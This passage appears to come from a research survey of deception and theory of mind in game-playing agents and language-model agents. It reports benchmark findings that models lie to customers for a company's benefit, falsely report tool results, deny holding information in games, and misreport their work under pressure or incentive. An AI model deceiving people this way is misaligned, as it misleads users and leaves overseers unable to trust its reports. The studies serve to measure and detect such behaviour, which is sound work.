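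De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, used a board game called Colored Trails. Three players each have a goal square and four coloured chips, and start at the centre of a board of 25 coloured squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that colour. A player gets 50 points for reaching its goal or loses 10 for each square it falls short, and gets 5 for each unused chip. Two players compete by each offering to swap chips with the third, the responder, which accepts whichever offer helps it more, or neither.

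A zero-order rival learns from experience which offers responders accept. A first-order rival also predicts what the other rival will offer. Suppose it expects the other rival to make either a useless offer or one worth 55 points to the responder, with equal chance. If it also offers the responder 55, it gains 75 if accepted, but it will lose a tie a quarter of the time, so its expected gain is 56.25. Offering 60 is better because the responder will certainly accept, and the first-order rival gains 70.

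In each run, the agents played 1,000 practice games and then one that counted, and the researchers averaged over 5,000 runs. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same throughout, a zero-order agent gained 14.8 points against a zero-order rival, and a first-order agent gained 16.8. When all of these changed for every game, the zero-order agent gained nothing and the first-order agent gained 22.0. The results for further orders resembled those in rock-paper-scissors:

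| Order added | Rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent one order lower | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| First | Up to 0.9 points per game | 2 points on a fixed board and 22 on changing boards, against a zero-order rival |
| Second | About as much as the first | A further gain, but on a fixed board only if the rival has theory of mind |
| Third | Less than 0.3 points per game | A small further gain |
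| Fourth | Little or nothing | No clear gain |

Much of the benefit of higher-order reasoning in the negotiations went to the responder. On the fixed board, two zero-order rivals gained 15.0 points each and the responder gained 21.4. With two second-order rivals, who each reasoned well about how to outbid the other, the responder gained 28.1 and the rivals gained 14.4 each.

### Why unpredictable settings favour depth

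The zero-order agent fails on changing boards because it keeps separate beliefs for each board. There are 5²⁵ ways to colour 25 squares with five colours, so it almost never sees the same board twice and keeps asking for all the responder's chips. A first-order agent can work out what the others want on a board it has never seen. Monte, Robalino and Robson (2012), in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"*, reach a similar conclusion with an evolutionary model in which theory of mind has a sharp advantage when the environment keeps producing new situations.

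According to De Weerd and colleagues, higher orders help more in competition than in cooperation because competitors try to be unpredictable, which makes it hard for a zero-order opponent to learn from their past moves. Cooperative partners try to be predictable, so simple learning often works.

The difference between 0 and 22 points exaggerates the effect, though, because it depends on a very crude zero-order learner. An agent could carry its experience from one board to the next by grouping offers by how many chips change hands, ignoring their colours. A later study of a two-player version found that zero-order agents that do this score reasonably well on new boards.

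These simulations also measure the value of predicting others, not the value of deceiving them. In the three-player negotiation, everyone can see all the chips and goals. The rock-paper-scissors agents choose moves at random, weighted by how likely each seems to win the current game, and don't plan to mislead anyone. Deceivers and honest negotiators both need to predict others.

### When negotiators can lie

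In *The Influence of Lying in a Negotiation Setting*, a master's thesis from the University of Groningen, Brok (2023) let agents lie about their goals in a version of Colored Trails. Two players take turns making offers, and neither knows the other's goal. With each offer, a player may send a message naming one of twelve squares as its goal. A player earns 500 points for reaching its goal and 50 for each unused chip.

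Brok compared five types of agent. The zero-order type sends random messages, which are usually true. The first-order and second-order types each come in a version that sends only true messages and a version that may send false ones. Each type played against every type, including its own, in both roles, for a total of 25,000 negotiations. Brok then repeated the experiment using only games in which some trade could help one player without hurting the other.

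| Agent | Average gain, all games | Average gain, games with a possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | 149 | 193 |
| First-order, true messages only | 176 | 229 |
| First-order, false messages allowed | 177 | 231 |
| Second-order, true messages only | 191 | 239 |
| Second-order, false messages allowed | 187 | 240 |

In the first experiment, higher-order agents gained significantly more than lower-order agents. Being able to send false messages made no significant difference to their gains at either order, even though agents with that option used it. About 91% of the messages from first-order agents that could send false ones were false, as were about 56% of those from second-order agents that could.

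In one game, a second-order agent raised its score from 250 to 950 by falsely naming square 9 as its goal. Its partner responded with an offer that let the agent reach its real goal. Partners were easy to fool because an agent with theory of mind believed the first message it received unless it had already ruled out the square named. Liars also suffered no penalty in later games.

Brok suggests that lying didn't help because the agents knew too little about each other. The first offer, for example, comes before either player has any evidence of the other's goal. Another reason may be that the players' interests partly coincide. A partner who is wrong about the liar's goal will tend to offer the liar chips for the wrong route.

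Misjudging the partner's depth doesn't seem to explain the result. Second-order agents expect a first-order partner. Against honest first-order partners, the liars averaged 190 whether they opened the negotiation or replied, while the honest agents averaged 187 when they opened and 194 when they replied. The partners earned less against liars (156 instead of 166, and 162 instead of 184), but scores varied so much that this could be chance.

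The "honest" second-order agents could still deceive, because the restriction applied only to messages. In an example from the thesis, an agent sends no message but makes an offer that would gain it nothing given its real goal. Its partner assumes that nobody would make such an offer, so it rules out the real goal and wrongly believes the goal is one of two other squares. Part of the gain from second-order theory of mind may therefore have come from deception, and the experiment compares false messages with true ones rather than deceivers with honest agents.

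The thesis's suggestion that honesty may be the best policy is therefore too strong. It also applies only to games in which both sides can gain from a deal. In the two-room game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, lying to a trusting target benefits the liar.

### The arms race

If reasoning one order deeper than an opponent gives an advantage, agents might keep evolving to reason more deeply. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) studies this with the Evolutionary Deception Game, a simulated society in which some agents deceive and others investigate deception, at different levels of theory of mind. The simulations produced a cycle of dominance in which investigators had to reason one level deeper than deceivers to dominate them. Population size and social learning also affected which strategies dominated.

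The "arms race" in the title therefore refers to the investigator's need to stay one level above the deceiver. A second-level investigator can dominate first-level deceivers but not second-level ones.

A race like this need not continue forever. Computation grows quickly with each level, but the gains had nearly disappeared by the fourth order in de Weerd and colleagues' simulations. If those gains are typical, even a small penalty for each added level would stop agents there.

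Evolution can also favour limited reasoning for reasons unrelated to the effort that reasoning takes. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, simulated populations playing the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or taking the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game. A player who reasons back from the final turn concludes that the other will always take first, and so takes immediately, while the pot is still small. Players who reason only a few steps ahead may let it grow. Strategies with limited reasoning flourished, provided that agents sometimes made reasoning mistakes and that waiting offered a tempting gain. The game involves no deception, but it shows that the deepest reasoner is not always the most successful.

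### Reading too much into a simple partner

An agent that expects a sophisticated opponent can also misread a simple one. Alon, Schulz and colleagues demonstrated this in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024), using the 12-round ultimatum game, in which a DoM(1) sender poses as a random sender to get the receiver to accept low offers.

A DoM(2) receiver recognizes the sender's disguise and deceives the sender in turn. If it would accept almost any offer, it rejects low ones as though it needed at least 0.35. The DoM(1) sender comes to believe that it does, and a sender that had planned to make low offers raises them. The extra depth helps here because the receiver is exactly one level above its opponent.

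The same receiver does worse with simpler partners. When the sender really is random, the DoM(2) receiver needs about five rounds to recognise this, compared with two for a DoM(0) receiver, because it has to consider that the sender might be faking randomness. The delay harms it only slightly.

A DoM(2) receiver makes its serious mistake when it takes a DoM(−1) threshold sender for a random one. The threshold sender starts with very low offers and raises them only after a rejection. The receiver expects a strategic sender to disguise itself by opening generously, so it concludes from the low offers that this sender is random and that rejecting them would be pointless. It accepts most of them, so the sender never has a reason to offer more, and the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its belief.

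By a rough calculation, a DoM(0) receiver that rejects six offers and then gets half of the money in each of the remaining six rounds earns 3 units in total, while a receiver that settles for 0.1 in every round earns 1.2.

Alon and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism for paranoia, in which people see hostile intentions in innocent behaviour. That fits the random sender, whom the receiver suspects of a trick. It fits the threshold sender less well, because there the receiver wrongly thinks that nobody is responding to it and becomes too compliant. Suspicion also depended on how precisely agents normally act. When the researchers made everyone's choices much noisier, the DoM(2) receiver no longer took randomness for a trick and instead mistook the random sender for a harmless DoM(1) sender that chose erratically.

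The loss comes more from the receiver's fixed assumption about others than from its depth. It considers only DoM(1) and random senders, so it cannot correctly model a DoM(−1) threshold sender. De Weerd and colleagues' agents keep their lower-order models and return to them when they predict better. In the negotiations on a fixed board, their fourth-order agents did no worse against a zero-order rival than first-order agents did. Even so, in rock-paper-scissors, a third-order agent that learned at the maximum speed lost on average to an opponent that never adapted, because it could not tell that opponent from a second-order one.

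### Detecting a deceiver without understanding it

A target that can protect itself only by modelling the deceiver needs ever greater depth of reasoning to be safe. *ℵ-IPOMDP* proposes a defence that doesn't require this added depth. Its example is a parasite that looks like an ant and enters a colony to steal food. The guards can't see through the disguise, but they could notice that this ant eats a lot and never works.

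Bayes' rule alone doesn't provide such an alarm, because it only compares the types the target already knows. One of them always comes out as the most probable, even if all of them fit badly. The defence therefore also checks whether the other agent's behaviour, and the target's reward so far, are typical of any known type. If they aren't, the target concludes that it is facing something outside its model and switches to a policy that doesn't depend on its beliefs about the other agent, such as refusing to cooperate.

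A simplified version of the check, using only the total offered so far, shows how it can work. Suppose a deceiver in the ultimatum game poses as a random sender by offering 0.5 and then offers 0.1 every time. Since a random sender makes all 11 possible offers equally often, the receiver can work out how often one would offer so little in total:

| Offers so far | Total offered by the deceiver | Chance that a random sender offers this little or less |
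|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 9.0% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.2% |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.5% |

A receiver that stops cooperating when this chance falls below 5% will stop after the fourth offer. It needs to know only how random senders behave, not what the deceiver plans.

The threat of refusal can also change what the deceiver does, because a DoM(1) sender that knows about the check can predict when it will trigger. To pass for a random sender and stay above the 5% limit after 12 rounds, it has to offer about 4.2 units in total, nearly as much as a random sender might, whereas its original plan would have given the receiver 1.6.

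This deters a sender more when the sender has more to lose. Suppose the receiver rejects everything once the alarm goes off. A sender with a threshold of 0.1 would get a total payoff of 2.8 from its original plan and about 6.6 if it avoided the alarm. For a sender with a threshold of 0.5, the figures are 1.2 and 1.8, so the threat deters it much less.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* tested its full defence mechanism in the ultimatum game and the row-and-column game. In both, the mechanism reduced exploitation by the deeper agent and made the players' earnings more equal.

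The alarm can also go off when nobody is deceiving anyone. With the 5% limit, a random sender triggers it if its first two offers add up to 0.2 or less, which happens about 5% of the time. False alarms can also occur in later rounds. A receiver that then rejects everything gives up an average of 5 units over the remaining ten rounds. A 1% limit would make false alarms rarer, but it would let the deceiver in the table continue until the sixth offer.

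An alarm also doesn't establish that the other agent is a deceiver. *ℵ-IPOMDP* assumes that the target's model fails only because its depth is limited. But the model could also fail because the other agent is honest and has preferences the target has never encountered, or because the target started with the wrong probabilities. The target's suspicious response would then punish the other agent for behaving in a way it didn't expect.

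### Whether shallow agents must lose

A DoM(0) agent can't work out what a DoM(1) deceiver is planning, but it can still limit its losses if it can recognise unusual behaviour and has a safe alternative. *ℵ-IPOMDP* starts from the claim that recursive models leave shallower agents "doomed to be manipulated" by deeper ones, but its defence shows that limited depth alone doesn't make this inevitable.

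Some games give the target a safe option from the start. In the two-room game, a target that ignores the message and tosses a coin finds the prize half the time, whatever the deceiver's order. In the row-and-column game, a column player that chooses left or middle by coin toss loses 2 points per round on average, whichever game it is in and whatever the row player does. A DoM(0) column player that is deceived by the DoM(1) row player loses 4.

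Always tossing a coin is safe, but a column player that does so still loses 2 against an honest row player, while a DoM(0) column player can read the honest player's moves and lose nothing. An alarm lets the target use the information in those moves until the target has a reason to stop. The alarm needs a history of moves, however, so in a game played only once the target has to decide without it whether to trust the other player.

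## Testing the definitions on language-model agents

Programmers write down the beliefs and aims of agents like Donald in advance, but nobody does this for a language model. To show that a model has deceived another agent, an experimenter therefore needs evidence that the model knew the truth, spoke in order to mislead, and left its target with a false belief. If the definition requires an advantage, the experimenter needs evidence of that too. Researchers now have workable measurements for most of these conditions, but they tend to apply only one or two at a time.

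### Checking what the agent knows

A chatbot that tells a customer something false may simply be wrong. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, address this by questioning the model before they test it. Their benchmark, KnownLieBench, makes the model a customer-service agent in one of eight fields, such as airline refunds or debt collection. A case runs as follows:

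1. The model reads the company's policy and the customer's record, then answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. There is no customer present and no incentive to answer either way.
2. If it answers correctly, it moves on to a conversation with a simulated customer. Its private instructions now favour the outcome the company prefers, but don't tell it to lie.
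3. After at most ten turns, the model grants or withholds the remedy.
4. A second model, GPT-5.1, looks for false claims and has to quote the exact words.

The customer has a right to the remedy in 64 of the 112 cases. A refusal is correct in the other 48, so these cases test whether the model and the judge can tell a justified refusal from a false one. Liu and colleagues also ran every case under two other conditions, one with an explicit instruction to deny the customer's right and one with no conflicting incentive.

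Across 18 models, the incentive alone produced lies in about a quarter of the cases, and the instruction produced them in about 69%. Individual models differed widely. These figures are for customers who started out distrustful:

| Model | Lies with an incentive only | Lies when instructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

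Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would look much alike in an experiment that only told models to lie. Telling a model to lie mostly measures whether it can and will follow an order to deceive, while giving it an incentive measures how readily it deceives without an order.

The company, not the model, gains from these lies. Bond and Robinson's definition requires a benefit to the communicator, so the lies count as deception under it only if we treat the company's goal as the model's own. They fit Sarkadi and colleagues' "ulterior goal" more easily.

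The knowledge check covers only the question the model answered, so it can't show that the model knew an invented fee or deadline was false. Liu and colleagues use the cases without a conflicting incentive to estimate how often such claims appear anyway. The check also takes place in a different context from the lie, and a language model's beliefs can shift with context. A model that answers a neutral question correctly may no longer hold that view several turns into a conversation with a customer.

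In a small pilot, Liu and colleagues looked for signs that a model knows the truth at the moment it answers. They gave two open-weight models 16 separate eligibility questions and translated the models' internal activations into the words they were inclined to produce. While the models read the question, the signal for "yes, eligible" was about equally strong whether they were instructed to be honest or to deny eligibility. When they began to answer, the signal was weaker under the instruction to deny. This pattern could arise because the models knew the truth and suppressed it, or because their view changed as they took on the role. Liu and colleagues don't treat the signal as a direct measure of belief.

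KnownLieBench also shows that a count of lies can differ widely from a count of deceptions. The simulated customers can look up the policy, and those with less trust do so more readily. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half of its cases whether trust started low or high, but 15% of its lies succeeded when trust started low and 47% when it started high. A lie succeeded if the customer neither caught it nor got the remedy. Donald would have told the truth to a customer who distrusted it, whereas these models lied about equally often at every level of trust. However, they could infer that level only from how the customer behaved.

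### Looking for intention

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as strategic behaviour that intentionally misleads others in order to win. The evidence it uses for intention is what agents write about their own plans. In the paper's Bidding Arena, two models compete for a client's contract. Each has a private profile of its real capabilities, costs and timelines, and the client sees only the bidders' statements. An auditing model with access to the profiles marks the false claims.

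When the instructions didn't mention deception, between 84% and 94% of single bids contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model. The experimenters then let each agent reflect on a session and rewrite its own instructions once. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns with deceptive content rose from 64% to 78%.

Ying and colleagues classified the agents' reflections to separate deliberate deception from error. When the experimenters gave no guidance about honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose deception in its reflections in 80% of turns, and the Qwen model did so in 60%. The researchers conclude that the agents deceived on purpose.

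Such reflections are weak evidence because they are also prompted text. A model can write a plausible explanation of a bid that had some other cause, or repeat what the experimenters told it. When the experimenters encouraged agents to mislead, 90% of Kimi K2's reflections expressed an intention to strengthen its deception, which may show only that it followed the guidance.

Ying and colleagues also asked the agents to assess their own claims and compared the answers with the auditor's. Agents given neutral or honest guidance acknowledged all their falsehoods. After guidance to deceive, when self-reports mattered most, Gemini missed 33% of its falsehoods and Qwen missed 30%. The researchers call this rationalisation, though the agents may instead have adopted a looser standard for what counts as false. No agent labelled an honest claim as deceptive, so in this experiment admitting deception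 was much better evidence than denying it.

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) collected similar "private thoughts" from agents in a game and left them out of the scoring. The program prompted the agents to write these thoughts, and the agents knew that it was recording them. An agent might also deceive without putting its plan into words.

A better test of intention is to remove the reason to deceive and see whether the deception stops. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, did this with a game in which two players each choose A or B, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The language model chooses, then sends a message, and then the other player chooses. Taylor and Bergen count the message as deceptive if it contradicts the model's actual choice. In a second version, the other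 player has already chosen, so the message can't influence anything. The table gives the number of deceptive messages in 144 games for the five models, all of them now old, that deceived significantly less in the second version:

| Model | Message can affect the other player | Message comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 5 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 5 |
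| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 0 |

The other three models rarely deceived in either version. Taylor and Bergen leave intention out of their definition, but this comparison is close to Ward and colleagues' test for it. Ward and colleagues ask what an agent would do if the effect were guaranteed, whereas here the effect is impossible. GPT-4 Turbo clearly passes the test. Llama 3 70B still contradicted its own choice in 25 games where it had nothing to gain, and in 32 games when every payoff was zero. Much of this model's apparent deception may therefore be confusion between its choice and its message.

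### Adding a reason to deceive

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and adds a reason to deceive. The benchmark contains 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional settings. Depending on the task, the agent must report on its use of tools, write or test code, or manage a long project while the facts change. In one example, a tool reports that a file doesn't exist, and a deceptive agent claims to have downloaded it.

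The neutral version of each task contains only routine requirements. The induced version adds pressure (a missed deadline may get the agent replaced), an incentive such as a reward or a ranking, an opportunity (nobody will check), or a conflict between accurate reporting and another demand. The facts, tools and materials stay the same. Averages for the nine models are:

| Type of task | Deception in the neutral version | Deception in the induced version |
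|---|---|---|
| Reporting on tool use | 10% | 51% |
| Coding | 10% | 37% |
| Long projects | 31% | 87% |

The induced rate was higher than the neutral rate for every model in every type of task. Some models with low neutral rates had high induced rates. On long projects, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3% to nearly 100%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 1.5% to 48%.

Xu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the situation in pursuit of the agent's objectives. The paired design supports calling the behaviour "goal-directed", since only the inducement differs between versions. It also comes close to meeting Chen and colleagues' requirement that a deceptive signal become more likely as its utility rises. However, some inducements are nearly orders. In one conflict, a department requires an agent reviewing a claim to preserve the original conclusion without reopening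 the review. Misreporting the evidence there could be obedience, much like the instructed lies in KnownLieBench. Such orders don't explain the whole result, because in the tool-use tasks the prospect of a gain produced the highest rate for eight of the nine models.

Adding inducements to deceive doesn't always increase deception. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool-use tasks with one inducement, then added up to three more. With one inducement, it deceived in 58.7% of tasks and refused 24.2%. With all four, it deceived in 19.3% and refused 57.0%. Many of its responses contained safety warnings, which suggests that it recognised the heavier manipulation. A test with crude inducements could therefore make a model look more honest than it is when the inducements are subtle.

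Xu and colleagues assume that the agent knows the facts because the prompt or a tool has supplied them. This is reasonable when a tool has just returned an error message. But in the long projects, the agent has to revise earlier records as new facts arrive, and an agent that lost track of the changes would look deceptive. That might partly explain why four models exceeded 50% even in the neutral version. Asking a neutral question just before the final report, as KnownLieBench does, would help to distinguish forgetting from deception. But forgetting alone can't easily explain the rise under inducement, because both versions contain the same facts and updates.

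### Effects on other agents

DecepEval measures what an agent reports but not what anyone comes to believe. In games with several language models, the targets of deception can react. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which a few impostors try to kill the crew without giving themselves away. The players, all running Llama 3.2, hold meetings and vote on whom to eject.

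The study sorts deceptive speech into falsification, concealment and equivocation (vague or evasive language that misleads but is technically true). Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive speech and falsification 2.2%. No type reliably predicted who would win.

This is poor evidence that the agents prefer subtle deception to lies. About 98% of what they said was a suggestion or request, such as a proposal to check a certain room next, and such speech asserts little that could be false. A player who claims to have been nearby but seen nothing may also be telling the truth. The classifier labels the wording of an utterance, and nobody checked what the speaker knew. Equivocation did increase with the number of players ejected (correlation about 0.56). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion, but longer games also give players more chances to talk and to eject someone.

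The effects on targets' beliefs are also hard to determine because the study measures votes and wins, which depend on much besides belief. A crew member might vote for an innocent player because an impostor misled it, or because it guessed.

Casey and colleagues' game, Four Bridges, makes it clearer who knows what. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone in the room, 1 point each to two agents that share it, and nothing to a larger group. An agent that chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. The program reveals which room this is to one agent, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. Each of eight models played the informed agent 49 times.

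The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of all runs. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. These figures use a broad definition, for which Casey and colleagues cite Chisholm and Feehan: an agent deceives if it neither shares the information that others need nor uses it to help them. In 69% of its runs, Grok 4.6 only stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone else to the death room. If those runs did not count as deceptive, its rate would be 31%. Claude Opus 5's rate would still be at least 90%, because it proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs.

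Even this proposal needn't create a false belief about the room. Suppose the listener thinks that each room has a one in four chance of being deadly and that the speaker knows no more than it does. The suggestion then gives the listener no reason to change its estimate, so it remains ignorant of the danger. But it falsely believes that nobody knows which room is deadly, and the innocent-sounding suggestion helps maintain that belief. Under definitions of deception that include maintaining a false belief, the speaker deceives the listener about what the speaker knows.

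When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them had the information, deception in the broad sense fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 90% to 0% and Claude Opus 5 from 100% to 18%. Lying became more common, however. False statements about a room or about the agent's own knowledge were the main form of deception in one run of the original game but in 42 runs of this version, 28 of them by Grok 4.6. In 39 of the 42, the informed agent denied having the information.

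The outcome of the original game is weak evidence of who deceived whom. At least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 94% of runs, and this fell only to 81% when the informed agent named the room. Agents that want rooms to themselves tend to spread out over all four, so one of them enters the death room even without deception. Many agents also doubted honest warnings, and those that expressed doubt entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

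A separate experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. In it, the informed agent was Qwen3.6-27B, and the others were three copies of Gemma 4 31B. Without intervention, the informed agent was deceptive in 86% of 49 runs, and somebody entered the death room in 92%. When the researchers pushed its activations strongly towards honesty, both figures fell to zero. Only the informed agent had changed, so its behaviour must have made the difference. But the experiment mostly compares warning the others with not warning them. To show that a misleading suggestion did more harm than silence, the researchers would also need runs in which the informed agent said nothing.

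### What each study verifies

The six studies use different definitions and check different parts of them:

| Study | What counts as deception | Knowledge of the truth | Intention | False belief in the target | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A false claim despite knowing the customer's rights | Verify it with a neutral question | Compare cases with and without an incentive | Infer it from whether the customer catches the lie | Record whether the company keeps the remedy |
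| Ying and colleagues | Intentionally misleading others in order to win | Assume it from the private profile | Read it from the agent's reflections | Don't measure it separately | Measure contracts won |
| Taylor and Bergen | A message that contradicts the sender's choice and could benefit it | Assume it, since the model has just chosen | Test it by making the message useless | Don't measure it | Set it through the payoffs |
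| Xu and colleagues | Misrepresenting the situation in pursuit of a goal | Assume it from the prompt and tool output | Test it in part by adding inducements | Don't measure it | Describe it in the prompt |
| Milkowski and Weninger | Falsification, concealment or equivocation | Assume it | Assume it from the player's goals | Infer it from votes and wins | Measure wins, and find no reliable link |
| Casey and colleagues | Neither sharing needed information nor using it to help | Supply it in a private message | Vary what the others know, but don't require it | Infer it from the rooms chosen | Measure points |

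The evidence is weakest for the target's false belief, although most definitions depend on it. When the target is also a language model, an experimenter could measure its belief directly by asking it, before and after the message, how likely each room is. Comparing its answers with those of an identical copy that received no message would show whether the deceiver caused the belief.

The rates in these studies are not comparable because the benchmarks count different things. Claude Sonnet 5 lied to 2% of customers in KnownLieBench when it had only an incentive, while it deceived in 79% of the induced long projects in DecepEval. The model may also behave differently in the two settings.

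### Deceiving a target that expects a lie

In all of these studies, an agent can succeed with a simple trick on a target that trusts it. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, July 2023) tested whether models could also handle a target that expects a trick. In one scenario, a burglar asks which room holds an expensive item. In a variant, the model decides which of two boxes to label as containing the item. Because the prompt gives the model the goal of stopping the theft, the test measures its ability to deceive rather than its inclination to.

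In the harder version, a friend tells the model that the burglar knows it plans to trick him. The right answer is then a double bluff, in which the model points to the room or labels the box that really holds the item. GPT-4 gave the deceptive answer this often:

| Task | Pointing out a room | Labelling a box |
|---|---|---|
| The burglar suspects nothing | 98.33% | 100% |
| The burglar expects a trick | 11.67% | 62.08% |
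| The burglar expects a trick, and the model reasons step by step | 70% | 72.92% |

GPT-4 averaged about 99.16% on the two simple tasks. It scored 12% on the harder room task, where guessing would have been right half the time, so it usually gave the answer that fits an unsuspecting burglar. But when Hagendorff only asked where a forewarned person would look, GPT-4 was right in 95% of the room stories and 99% of the box stories. It could predict how such a person would respond to a message, but usually failed to use that prediction when choosing one. ChatGPT scored 6% and 3% on the harder tasks, and step-by-step reasoning didn't significantly improve its scores.

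GPT-4's 70% is harder to interpret. If it worked out some of the answers and guessed the rest, it worked out only 40%, since half of the remaining 60% would be right by luck. If it fell back on the simple lie, which is the wrong answer here, whenever it failed, it worked out all 70%. Its score without step-by-step reasoning supports the second reading.

Most evidence about newer models comes from related tasks. The newer models in Slater and colleagues' experiment handled second-order beliefs well, but their targets never suspected a trick. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 62% of the second-order questions that You and colleagues designed to rule out shortcuts. These questions test whether a model can tell what somebody believes, which is the part of Hagendorff's task that GPT-4 already did well, though on easier stories.

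### Second-order beliefs in a game of hidden roles

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, approach higher-order deception from the detector's perspective. They define deception as intentionally leading a target to form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, to advance the deceiver's own goal. Falsity here depends on what the deceiver believes, as it does for Simpson.

Saad and colleagues also state that a deceiver operates one order of theory of mind above its target, so a detector has to model how the deceiver is modelling it. They take this claim from earlier theory and don't test it. The claim resembles the fourth condition in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, and bluffs between poker players with the same order of theory of mind are a counterexample to both.

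The corpus consists of 250 simulated games of *Avalon*. Three Good players and two Evil ones send teams on quests, and an Evil team member can secretly make a quest fail. After each quest the players discuss what happened, and a Good player called the Investigator tries to identify the Evil pair. For each of the 1,000 rounds, the corpus records the Investigator's suspicions and what the Investigator thinks each player believes. For strongly suspected players, it adds a second-order belief about what the player wants the Investigator to believe and why. In one game, a quest by two players fails, and one of them deflects the other's accusation. The Investigator infers that this player expects the ambiguity about who made the quest fail to delay any accusation.

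Language models wrote almost all of the dialogue, following instructions about which of 37 tactics each speaker should use. Another model wrote the Investigator's reasoning without knowing the players' roles. These annotations therefore don't measure what a deceiver believed. By the end of the game, the Investigator's reasoning correctly identified both Evil players in 93.2% of games, compared with 16.7% for a random pair. That supports its conclusions about who was Evil, but doesn't show that the suspected players had the thoughts the Investigator attributed to them. The corpus specifies a level of manipulative skill for Evil players but not a depth of reasoning, so it couldn't show whether deceivers reason one order above their targets.

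Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to produce such reasoning. On 25 new games, the best trained version identified exactly the two Evil players in 18, as did Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. Before training, Qwen3-8B did so in 6 or 12, depending on the prompt.

The results were weaker on 20 games played by people. Every trained version beat the untrained model when scored round by round, but not always in its final verdict. The version that solved 72% of the simulated games solved 35% of the human ones, while the untrained model solved 20% or 40%. The training runs differed in their rewards and in whether they included the tactic labels, but all of them included second-order beliefs, so it is also unclear how much those beliefs contributed. To find out, the researchers would have to train a detector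 without them.

### Counting the events behind a nested belief

For each nested question, You and colleagues count the events behind it and call this number its effective order, r. To calculate r, they go through the chain of believers one layer at a time and find the latest event that settles the belief at each layer. They count each different event once, so r can never exceed the number of layers.

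Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are keeping track of a key, and the question is where Ada thinks Ben thinks Cleo thinks it is:

| Event | Who sees it | Belief that it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone puts the key in the red box. | All three, together | Where Ada thinks Ben thinks Cleo thinks it is: red |
| 2. Someone moves it to the blue box. | Ada and Ben, together | Where Ada thinks Ben thinks it is: blue |
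| 3. Someone moves it to the green box. | Ada, alone | Where Ada thinks it is: green |

Three different events determine the three layers, so r is 3 and the answer is "red". In the example where four people all watch someone move a cake, r is 1.

You et al. applied the measure to the highest level of several existing tests. Only 36.2% of the second-order questions in ToMi and 6.6% of the second-order location questions in ExploreToM had a separate event for each layer. In Hi-ToM, 89 of the 120 fourth-order questions needed only one or two events. Often the same event was decisive for several people, or they had seen different events that didn't move the object. In other questions, the story stated the nested belief.

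Such shortcuts can raise scores considerably. People in a small pilot answered 41.7% of fourth-order questions correctly when a shallower route was available and 6.7% when it was not. Models also take the shallower route when it leads to the wrong answer. At the fourth order, 75% of the wrong answers from Gemma 4 31B and 50% of those from Qwen3-32B would have been correct for a shallower question. For these errors, You et al. hid individual paragraphs of the story from the models' attention. The paragraph that mattered most was the source of the shallower belief in 81% of cases for one model and 90% for the other.

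Effective order describes a question rather than the respondent's mind. A high value means that one event can't settle several layers, but You and colleagues note that it doesn't establish the minimum reasoning a respondent needs, and that the answers to different layers may still coincide. The measure also treats beliefs as all or nothing, so it leaves out degrees of trust, which a deceiver usually has to estimate when choosing between a lie and a double bluff.

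### Claims that a model deceives at order n

Most of the deception in these benchmarks requires at most a first-order deceiver. An agent that invents a refund policy or hides a failed download only needs to expect that its audience will believe it. The agents in Four Bridges that denied knowing about the death room aimed at a second-order belief, because they wanted the other players to be wrong about what they themselves knew. But a model may have learned from human text that people with secrets deny having them, without working out what the other players believe, and the game provides no way to tell which explanation is right.

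Passing even Hagendorff's harder task would not establish second-order deception, because the prompt states that the burglar knows about the planned trick. Direct statements like this lower a question's effective order, and a model could pass by learning to tell the truth whenever someone has warned the target. The poor scores of the 2023 models are therefore more informative than a high score from a newer model would be.

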